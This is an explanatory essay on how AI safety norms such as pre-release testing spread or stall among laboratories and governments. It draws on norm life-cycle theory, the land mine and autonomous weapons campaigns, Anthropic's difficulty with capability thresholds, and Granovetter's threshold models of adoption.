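# How AI safety norms spread or stall across laboratories and governments

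## What a safety norm is and how researchers explain its spread

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what a responsible developer or government does about the risks of artificial intelligence. Many of the norms discussed since 2023 concern laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A typical norm is that a laboratory should test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon or to break into a computer network unaided.

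Political scientists and sociologists have studied for decades how expectations of this kind spread. Most of their cases have little to do with computing, such as women's right to vote, the ban on land mines and the rules of war. The theories they drew from those cases help explain why some AI safety practices spread and others stall, though they need some adjustment to apply to AI.

### Norm, commitment, standard and law

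Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who gave the field much of its vocabulary, define a norm in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "Appropriate" implies that people approve of those who comply and think less of those who don't. "Identity" means that the standard applies to a particular kind of actor. For example, many people expect a laboratory to test whether its model could help someone make bioweapons, but nobody expects this of a student who adapts a small model at home.

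A commitment is narrower than a norm. It is a public promise by a particular company or government, such as a laboratory's promise to test its models, and critics can cite it later. Where testing is a norm, critics may also fault a laboratory that skips the tests without ever having promised to run them. A commitment can exist without a norm if a company breaks its promise and nobody objects.

A technical standard specifies how to carry out a practice. For model testing, it would cover which questions testers ask the model, how long they have, and what score counts as dangerous. Two laboratories can share the norm of testing but use methods so different that nobody can compare their results.

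Law adds the state's power to punish. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, by Posner and Rasmusen, defines a norm as a social rule that does not depend on government to issue or enforce it. Guilt, shame and sanctions from other people enforce it instead. On this definition, pre-release testing would stop being a norm once a legislature required it. Finnemore and Sikkink's usage suits AI better because the same expectation can begin as a laboratory's habit, become a promise and end up in a statute, and still be a norm. They also treat writing a norm down as one of the ways it gains strength.

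Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look at what it leads people to say. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it gave evidence of a norm against them, because without one it would have had no need to explain. By the same reasoning, if a laboratory releases an untested model and publishes an excuse, such as that the model is only a minor update, that is evidence of a testing norm. If the laboratory offers no excuse and nobody complains, that is evidence against one. Finnemore and Sikkink treat whether a norm exists and whether people comply with it as separate questions, because otherwise researchers couldn't ask whether the norm changes behavior.

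A norm can succeed without being good. Norms of racial superiority and imperial rule were once strong, and the people who promote a norm consider it good.

### Emergence, cascade, internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of three stages, with different people acting from different motives in each.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. The rule that armies treat medics and the wounded as neutrals goes back to him. Finnemore and Sikkink find people like Dunant very hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, but they add that many entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against them. Suffragists, for example, had to persuade other women that the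 vote was in women's interest.

Norm entrepreneurs persuade people largely by naming and dramatising a problem so that it connects with what they already believe. The norms they promote have to compete with existing ones. Dunant's colleagues had to talk commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and anyone who promotes testing before release faces the older expectation that software companies release products quickly and fix them later. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and that organisation influences their message. At the World Bank, staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. A laboratory is an awkward base for promoting testing because it also has models to sell.

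If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, to adopt women's suffrage, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The land mine ban had the support of 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997 and of 124 by December. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third threshold as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or where to expect it.

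They add that some adopters matter more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, or if it has unusual moral standing. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up. South Africa under Nelson Mandela had the moral standing. Support didn't have to be unanimous, since the ban spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

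The one-third fraction loses most of its meaning when applied to laboratories, because a third of half a dozen leading laboratories is only two companies. The idea of a critical adopter applies much better. If testing is meant to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, one leading laboratory that refuses to test can defeat that purpose, however many smaller firms have signed up.

After the tipping point, the norm spreads in a cascade, in which each adoption makes the next more likely. States that have already adopted it, campaign networks and international organisations press the remaining states with praise, censure and sometimes material rewards or penalties, a process Finnemore and Sikkink call socialization. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and published reports of violations. Governments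 give way because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Domestic pressure is indispensable before the tipping point but matters much less after it. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 had a strong suffrage movement of its own, but after 1930 countries did so without such pressure.

Internalization is the final stage of a norm's spread, when people comply without thinking about it. Professions contribute much to this, since training teaches people what to value as well as what to do, and repetition turns conduct into habit. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote. A testing norm would have reached this stage if an engineer who was asked to release an untested model simply found the request odd.

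### Four ways one adoption leads to another

This account explains the cascade mainly by standing and self-image. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) consider a wider range of causes in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, which examines why so many countries took up free markets and democracy within a generation. The share of democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. They call this kind of spread diffusion only if a government's decision depends systematically on what other governments decided earlier. The alternative is that each government responded separately to its own circumstances, which is a serious possibility for AI too. For example, five laboratories might begin testing for biological risks in the same year because all their models became good at biology that year, not because any laboratory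 followed another.

Their four mechanisms are coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They wrote about governments, so applying the four to companies is an extension.

**Coercion** occurs when a strong country or institution uses threats, loan conditions, or control of information to change a weaker one's incentives. For example, the European Union's AI Act binds companies that place models on the European market, so an American laboratory may run a test it thinks pointless to keep its European customers. According to Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who wants to show coercion must identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted this policy, and trace how the pressure reached the adopter. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review, separates coercion from the other mechanisms on the ground that policymakers who are forced to adopt a policy are not really responding to one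 another's choices.

**Competition** operates between equals. Governments that would rather keep a tax or regulation drop it when a rival for the same investment does so first. Strict regulation can last while all comparable countries maintain it, but can collapse once one of them abandons it. Similarly, a laboratory may cut its testing from weeks to days because a competitor is about to release a model. Competition can also encourage testing if corporate customers prefer suppliers who can show results. The effect depends on a company's direct rivals, and its general exposure to the market predicts little if those rivals have not changed their practices.

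**Learning** means that someone else's experience changes an adopter's beliefs about what works. For example, a laboratory might publish that its tests revealed a dangerous ability before release, leading others to add the same test. Adoption should then follow visible success. But learners can draw the wrong lesson because they focus on conspicuous cases and people they already talk to. They can also herd, with everyone copying a few leaders despite private doubts.

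**Emulation** is even less tied to results. Simmons and colleagues cite sociologists who found that nations copied successful peers almost as a ritual. A safety framework describes how a laboratory tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. A new laboratory might publish one mainly because serious laboratories have them.

These mechanisms can lead the same organizations to adopt a norm, but they give different reasons to expect adoption to last. A laboratory that tests because its rivals do has a reason to stop when they stop, while one that has learned that testing catches real problems does not. Under emulation, a company can also copy a document without doing the work behind it.

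### Adoption on paper

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's official rules and its daily work decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources, but general rules fit specific daily tasks poorly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. So organisations let their practice diverge from the rules and make it hard to inspect. They keep goals vague, hand difficult work to professionals whom nobody checks closely, and avoid collecting figures on performance. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure.

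Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because categories are easier to deal with than inspections. Meyer and Rowan expected all this to be most common where output is hard to judge, and the safety of an AI model is very hard to judge. A laboratory could have a testing policy, a testing team and a published report for every model, and still fix each release date before the results come in. Meyer and Rowan also noted that organisations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures but vary a good deal in practice. Similar safety frameworks at different laboratories are therefore weak evidence that the laboratories behave alike.

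They argued that public professions of good faith can bind the people who make them, and that staff who believe in an official policy may work hard behind the scenes to make it true, so decoupling is not always harmful. By this reasoning, even a testing policy adopted only for show gives employees something to appeal to.

### Organised resistance

Some actors neither adopt a norm nor pretend to. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) calls the defenders of an existing norm "antipreneurs" and argues that they hold advantages earlier research overlooked. An entrepreneur has to establish both that there is a problem and that the proposed norm would solve it, while an antipreneur needs to win only one of those arguments. Most people also favour arrangements they know, and the failings of an untried rule are easy to imagine. Formal procedures, such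 as vetoes and supermajority requirements, add to the advantage.

Whaling shows how a voting rule can favor whichever side defends the existing policy. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling recruited new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and won a moratorium that year. The same rule now protects the moratorium, and Japan, which once defended the existing policy, became the challenger. When Bloomfield wrote, the commission's 89 members were split about evenly. Bloomfield estimated that about 45 new pro-whaling members would restore the three-quarters majority, but it would take about 89, even if nobody joined the other side.

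AI developers have long decided for themselves when their products are ready. Opponents of compulsory testing can argue that nobody has shown serious harm or that the tests are too immature to rely on, and either argument may be right. Once a testing law passes, though, it is the opponents who need a majority, to repeal it.

Bloomfield discusses a 2013 proposal by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann that disputes about when a norm applies tend to strengthen it, while disputes about whether it is right at all tend to weaken it. A dispute over whether a minor update needs new tests would be the first kind. Bloomfield replies that the proposal holds less well for new norms, because they need precedents. Opponents can prevent a new norm from becoming established if they keep finding reasons why it doesn't apply to the case at hand.

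### Objections to the life cycle

Bloomfield's larger complaint is that researchers built the early models on successful norms, because failed campaigns are seldom studied. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many emerging norms never tip, and they mention the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also organised and which never reached a critical mass. The objection still seriously weakens the one-third rule. Cases that tipped can show that tipping seldom comes early, but not how often a norm stalls after reaching a third of its possible adopters, which anyone counting signatures on an AI pledge would want to know.

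The stages also suggest that norms develop in only one direction. Bloomfield found that the early literature assumed steady progress towards liberal norms and treated resistance mainly as something that fails. Later models make the sequence less rigid. *International norm development and change*, an article on public health law, uses a scheme by the scholar Stoeva that runs from an initial idea through framing, coalition-building and negotiation to codification and practice. The stages can overlap, and the process can return to an earlier stage or end at any point. AI laboratories revise their safety policies often enough for researchers to test which direction the policies move in, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes doing this by coding successive versions.

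Krook and True (2010), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, criticise the standard models on different grounds, for treating a norm's content as fixed while it spreads. In their view, norms often spread because they are vague enough for each adopter to interpret in its own way, and the argument over their content continues after adoption. They traced two norms that 189 states endorsed at the United Nations women's conference in Beijing in 1995. The first, equal participation in decision-making, had grown out of a much narrower demand for the right to vote and stand for office. Under the second, "gender mainstreaming", governments were to consider the effects of every policy on women and men, but some programmes carried out in its name became a pretext for abolishing policies aimed at women.

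The meaning of "testing before release" can vary in the same way. It can mean an afternoon of questions from the company's own staff, or weeks of access for outside experts with power to delay the launch. If the meaning changes as the phrase spreads, a count of adopters combines different practices. But Krook and True's approach also has a drawback, because a researcher who lets the meaning change freely has no fixed standard for judging whether a laboratory broke the norm. One workable compromise is to record what the norm required on a given date and treat later changes in meaning as findings.

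### Selected commitments and laws since 2023

- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing before release.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety test results; President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
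- November 2023: Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
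- February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the Paris summit declaration.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with effect from January 2027.
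- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley.
- February 2026: Anthropic issues a major revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

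## Choosing and wording a norm that others can adopt

A norm's wording affects who can accept it and whether anyone will notice when an adopter breaks it. Political scientists have linked the spread of norms to four features: the norm concerns a clear act, it prevents bodily harm that follows from the act through a short chain of causes, it fits norms that people already accept, and the organisations that set a campaign's agenda take it up. Three campaigns against weapons offer a test of these findings. Large groups of governments banned land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but by late 2026 governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

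### Features that help a norm spread

Several scholars reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink argue that clear, specific norms influence conduct more than ambiguous or complex ones. If the norm is "Outside experts test the model for ten days before release", a laboratory knows what to do and everyone else knows what to look for. "Release models responsibly" is too vague for either. Krook and True found that norms often spread because they are vague. Both claims can hold, because a vague norm is easier to get adopted but less likely to change what its adopters do.

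Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people are especially effective across cultures, particularly when few steps separate the act from the injury. They made a similar claim about norms of legal equality. Finnemore and Sikkink explain that these claims would account for the success of the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, and for the failure of the temperance movement. They might also explain why norms against smoking grew stronger once people learned that smoke harms bystanders.

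Richard Price, who studied the land mine campaign, found that its organisers won support with graphic images of injuries. But Price's earlier work on chemical weapons suggests that the severity of harm alone does not explain why a ban takes hold. Price argues that these weapons are no more terrible than others that armies still use, and that the ban on them has lasted partly because people associate them with poison, which older rules had already outlawed.

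Campaigners can create some of this fit through the words they choose. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support while they used that name, because many people value male circumcision. They gained support when they called the practice "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women, which linked it to established human rights norms.

The long chain of causes between an AI model and any harm makes AI safety norms harder to promote. A land mine injures the person who steps on it, but an AI model contributes to a biological attack only if someone gets past its safeguards, receives advice that makes a real difference, succeeds in the laboratory and then releases the result. Opponents of a testing norm can dispute each of these steps, and its promoters have to argue mostly from test results rather than injuries.

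Fit with existing norms helps more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Eleven cover biological weapons, which governments outlawed long ago, and eleven cover cyberattacks. Most countries already treat both as crimes. Bodily harm can't fully explain the coverage, because cyberattacks seldom injure anyone directly. Only three of the frameworks list misalignment or loss of control under those names, and no older norm covers a machine that escapes its makers' control. Companies may also favour biological and cyber risks because they know better how to test for them.

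The last feature is who takes up the cause. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter introduces *"Lost" Causes* (2014), a book about why some issues attract global attention and others don't. Carpenter's answer centres on vetting by a few leading organisations, which decide which issues deserve a campaign. The form of their support matters too. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012, it published a full report. The political science blog Duck of Minerva considered this a much stronger signal than a press release because it committed staff and thought to the issue. The report also narrowed a debate in which people had confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and critics had objected to them on many unrelated grounds.

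### Land mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines match the theory closely. The victim sets off the mine, often long after the war has ended, and the mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. The laws of war already required armies to make that distinction.

In the mid-1990s, talks on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement whose members decide by consensus, produced only modest limits because the heaviest users could block anything stronger. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997; Finnemore and Sikkink counted 124. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer the mines. They have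 four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they can't attach reservations.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode go on killing people, much as mines do. Campaigners could therefore reuse the argument and method of the campaign against mines. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, they tried the consensus forum once, in 2006, and then moved to separate talks led by Norway. In December 2008, 94 states signed the resulting ban in Oslo.

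The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the bans spread quickly partly because of this opposition. In Petrova's account, the early growth came from countries that wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners who praised them for it, rather than from the shaming of laggards and imitation of peers that most theories emphasise. The opposition plausibly helped because smaller countries find it easier to lead when the great powers are not doing so. This applies only partly to AI, because a country without a leading laboratory can win praise for supporting a testing norm but has no advanced models of its own to test.

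Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, Global Rift reports, and for years even the large countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using them. The United States, for example, used them only once after the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

The landmine treaty is now in serious trouble. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 member states and 31 outside. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Lebanon has joined, which brings membership to 162. In December 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic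 limits on American use of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts that treaty's membership at 124 countries.

The mine ban's absolute wording made this retreat visible, because each departing government had to give formal notice and wait six months while other members criticised it. Ukraine tried a less conspicuous way out in July 2025, when it declared that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The other members replied that the text allows no suspension, and that a country at war can't withdraw either. But the same wording left frightened governments with no option except leaving. An exception for invasion might have kept all five in the treaty,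 though it would have permitted mines in the wars where armies most want to use them.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, has opposed such weapons since April 2013. Human Rights Watch and other leading organisations from the earlier campaigns backed it from the start, and it could appeal to the same laws of war as those campaigns had.

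It has produced results much more slowly. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons again failed to authorise treaty negotiations. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Countries that wanted binding rules, including Ireland, Brazil and Austria, softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving without any agreement.

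By the campaign's own count, 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. That is about half of the world's states, well past the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm may reach a tipping point. But being open to negotiation is a much weaker commitment than adopting a ban. The figure therefore does less to refute the one-third rule than to show the danger of counting supporters without checking what they support.

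Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer blame part of the delay on how the campaign copied its predecessors. IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises their argument that governments can't ban autonomous weapons as a category. An inspector can pick up and count mines, but autonomy is something a weapon does, and the same missile might attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software and settings. Rosert and Sauer therefore want governments to require human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target, which turns the ban into a positive duty.

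Campaigners had described mines as indiscriminate, and many said the same of autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that this objection, the campaign's main argument, lapses once a machine can distinguish civilians from soldiers. They would put human dignity first, because an objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. A promoter of AI testing faces a similar choice. If the argument for testing is that models make elementary mistakes, it weakens as models improve, whereas the argument that a capable model might help someone do serious harm grows stronger.

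Wording is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the campaigns. The land mine and cluster munition campaigners each left the consensus forum after a single failure, whereas the opponents of autonomous weapons have stayed in it for more than a decade. Major armies also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. A fourth suggests that wording does matter, even in a difficult forum. In 1995 the members of the same convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The weapon was easy to describe and the injury easy to imagine, but it may also have helped that few armies had much to lose.

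### Three forms of AI safety norm

The form of an AI safety norm determines much of what its promoters can later ask of adopters. A ban forbids an activity, an if-then commitment requires safeguards if a certain event occurs, and a duty to publish requires disclosure but leaves most decisions to the company.

The best-known proposal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support for doing so.

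A breach of a ban on superintelligence would be hard to recognise in time. A company that trains a more capable general model can say that the model is not superintelligent, and this may be true of every model until the one that breaches the ban. A ban on autonomous weapons has the same problem, because both bans forbid a level or kind of performance rather than an object. Legislators could ban something easier to measure, such as training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, but that would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need less computing.

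People who don't build AI, and most governments, would give up little by accepting a ban on building superintelligence, but a laboratory that is trying to build it would have to abandon its central project. A ban can therefore attract an enormous number of supporters without being adopted by any of the laboratories whose adoption matters most. Signing the statement also expresses only support, so a professor or a singer who signs it has made no promise that anyone could check.

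An if-then commitment requires less at the outset. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a stated level of capability, such as being able to assist in creating biological weapons (Anthropic 2026, announcing the policy's third version). The company grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third in detail and left the fourth and above largely blank, because it couldn't yet tell what more capable models would require.

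People who disagree about the danger can accept the same if-then commitment. A company that doubts models will ever help anyone build a weapon expects to give up little by making the promise, while a company that expects the danger soon gets a plan in advance. Several leading laboratories adopted commitments of this kind. To detect a breach, though, an outsider needs to know whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company usually holds the evidence on both.

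A duty to publish is easier for outsiders to check. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework and publish it on its website, including the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Anyone can see whether the document is there. The developer must also follow its framework, but outsiders would find a breach of that requirement much harder to detect.

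Nearly any laboratory, including one that considers the severe risks exaggerated, could accept a duty to publish a framework, because it decides what the framework promises. The main objection to this kind of norm is that a company can comply in full by publishing a weak plan and following it. The duty does, however, give employees, journalists and rivals a text they can compare with those of other companies.

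### Why Anthropic found its thresholds hard to apply

An if-then commitment depends on someone being able to tell when the "if" has come true. The thresholds for biological risk show how much judgement this takes. These are some of the wordings in force in December 2025, as collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Company | Whom the model would help | How much help counts |
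|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them obtain and use a weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | People with a science education, for known threats, or experts, for new ones | "Meaningful uplift" |
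| Magic | Non-experts | Enough to make a viable pandemic agent |

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" don't specify how much help is too much. Most of these thresholds also call for a comparison with what people could do without the model. Researchers can make that comparison directly with an uplift trial, in which one group of novices works with the model, another works without it, and the researchers measure how far each gets.

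Anthropic reports that capability levels set in advance turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer cite those tests as evidence that the risk is low. The results do not prove that the risk is high either, since a model may know a great deal of biology without enabling a novice to do the practical work. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

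Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. These included automatic filters that block dangerous biological content, and the company found them affordable to run. But the uncertainty hurt its plan to influence governments and competitors. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it strong evidence to show them, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking them to bear the same costs.

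Anthropic expects the higher levels to be even harder to meet. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The revised policy drops a pledge to pause and separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a risk report every three to six months and public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic has therefore moved partly from if-then commitments towards a duty to publish.

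Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, because ambiguous thresholds give a company a convenient reason to loosen its promises. The wordings in the table still make the explanation credible, since several of its competitors rely on the same undefined terms. A clearer policy could require the safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold, which is roughly how Anthropic behaved in May 2025. But if every new model passes the quick tests, this rule turns the conditional promise into a permanent requirement. Companies that signed because they expected the condition never to arise would then have a reason to leave.

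### Demanding norms and popular ones

Promoters often have to choose between a demanding norm with few adopters and a weak one with many. Campaigners against landmines wrote an absolute ban, accepted that the United States, Russia and China would stay out, and recruited other countries afterwards. Opponents of autonomous weapons have instead stayed in a forum that includes the major military powers, and have so far secured only a promise of further drafting.

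The twelve company frameworks show a similar tension, in that more demanding promises are generally rarer. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven promise to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. The exception is protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies promise this even though strong security is expensive, presumably because it also protects their property.

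Starting with a few committed members makes most sense when each member's compliance does some good regardless of what others do. A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers even if its neighbours keep theirs. This reasoning has limits, since the governments closest to Russia withdrew from the mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026 after deciding that it was too dangerous to give up mines while Russia used them freely. Testing before release is of some use even if only one laboratory does it, because that laboratory may find a danger in its own model. But if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model untested, the public is still exposed, and the laboratory that tested has lost time. Promoters of AI norms therefore have a stronger reason to seek broad adoption than the mine campaigners had.

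Suppose a promoter wants a norm of testing before release and starts with a demanding version: "A laboratory gives an outside body thirty days of full access to each new model, and releases the model only if that body finds that it would not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon." This wording would put laboratories off because it delays each release by a month, exposes their most valuable product to outsiders and gives those outsiders a veto. It may also be unworkable. The outside body would face the same ambiguity Anthropic did, because quick tests prove little and laboratory trials take longer than thirty days. It would have to either block almost every advanced model or quietly lower its standard.

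A version for the widest possible membership might read, "Laboratories should carry out appropriate testing for serious risks before release." Every company could sign this immediately, and most could say they already comply. But a company could hardly breach it, because even a cursory check could count as appropriate, and a critic who disagreed would have nothing in the text to point to. The promoter could hope to tighten the wording later, but every signatory would have a reason to defend the version it had signed.

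A norm of disclosure falls between these: "At least seven days before releasing a new model, a laboratory publishes which severe risks it tested for, who ran the tests, how long they had, what access they had and what they found. If it skipped a test, it publishes the reason." This norm could not block a release, since a laboratory could publish alarming results and release the model a week later. The laboratory would also have to withhold some details, because a full account of what a model knows about biological weapons could help someone build one. Companies would also argue over whether a minor update is a new model.

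The disclosure norm is much less demanding than the thirty-day veto but no less precise, so anyone who looked would notice a late report or a missing answer. A promoter who has to make concessions to a reluctant laboratory can therefore shorten the notice period or drop a category of risk, and still keep the dates, names and results that would expose a breach.

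## Recruiting the first laboratories, and why adoption can stop

A promoter who has settled on a wording still has to find a first laboratory to adopt it, and then a second. Each will want to know who else has agreed. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models what can happen when each person's decision depends on what others have decided. Its main example is a riot, but the model is also meant to cover strikes, migration and new technologies. Applied to laboratories, it shows how a norm can stall after one adoption even though almost every laboratory is willing to join, and how it can collapse after all of them have joined.

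### Ten laboratories

In the model, a person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Joining a riot gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. Similarly, a laboratory that delays an AI model's release by two weeks to test it may lose fewer customers if its competitors delay theirs too.

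Suppose ten laboratories, A to J, are deciding whether to adopt a testing norm. A has a threshold of 0, so it will adopt the norm even if nobody else does. B will adopt it once one other laboratory has, C once two others have, and so on up to J, which waits for all nine. A adopts first, then B, then C, until all ten have adopted.

Now suppose that B gets a more cautious chief executive, who wants two other laboratories to go first. A adopts as before, but adoption stops there because B and C each require two earlier adopters and D requires three. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, while the number of adopters falls from ten to one.

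Anyone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first industry cared about safety and the second didn't. Granovetter warned against this inference. In his riot example, the two crowds differ by one person, but newspapers would report that radicals rioted in one town and that solid citizens watched a lone troublemaker in the other. Similarly, a safety norm with a single adopter may be much closer to success than it looks.

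*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for every laboratory to join. At every stage, the number of laboratories whose thresholds have been met must exceed the number that have already joined. The second example fails this condition as soon as one laboratory has joined, because only one has a threshold of 1 or less.

Recruiting any one more laboratory, even J, would restart the process. If the promoter persuades C to join early, for example, B sees two adopters and follows, then D, and the rest join as before. The inducement, such as a grant to pay for the first round of tests, could be temporary, because by the end every laboratory sees nine others and has no reason to leave. B and C are probably the easiest to persuade, since each needs to see only one more adopter before joining. A promoter who spends everything on winning and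 celebrating the pioneer may have nothing left to recruit either of them.

In practice nobody knows the thresholds, and luck matters a great deal. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city where thresholds were spread evenly. He calculated that in about half of them at most one person would riot, because either nobody had a threshold of 0, or one person did and nobody had a threshold of 1. For ten laboratories with thresholds drawn at random from 0 to 9, the chance that at most one adopts the norm is about 48 percent. Two countries with very similar AI industries could therefore end up with very different norms.

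The simple model also counts every adopter equally. Granovetter considered a version in which people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. A person who wants half the crowd to act first would normally stay out if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd are among the rioters, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Laboratories presumably give extra weight to their closest competitors. If B and C each counted A twice, the stalled adoption would resume without any new recruit.

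### How the laboratories can leave in turn

In the first example, all ten laboratories have adopted testing. If new investors make A abandon it, J leaves too, because it wanted nine others and now sees eight. Laboratory I wanted eight and now sees seven, so it also leaves. The departures continue down to B, which wanted one other and now sees none. Granovetter called this kind of chain a "reverse bandwagon".

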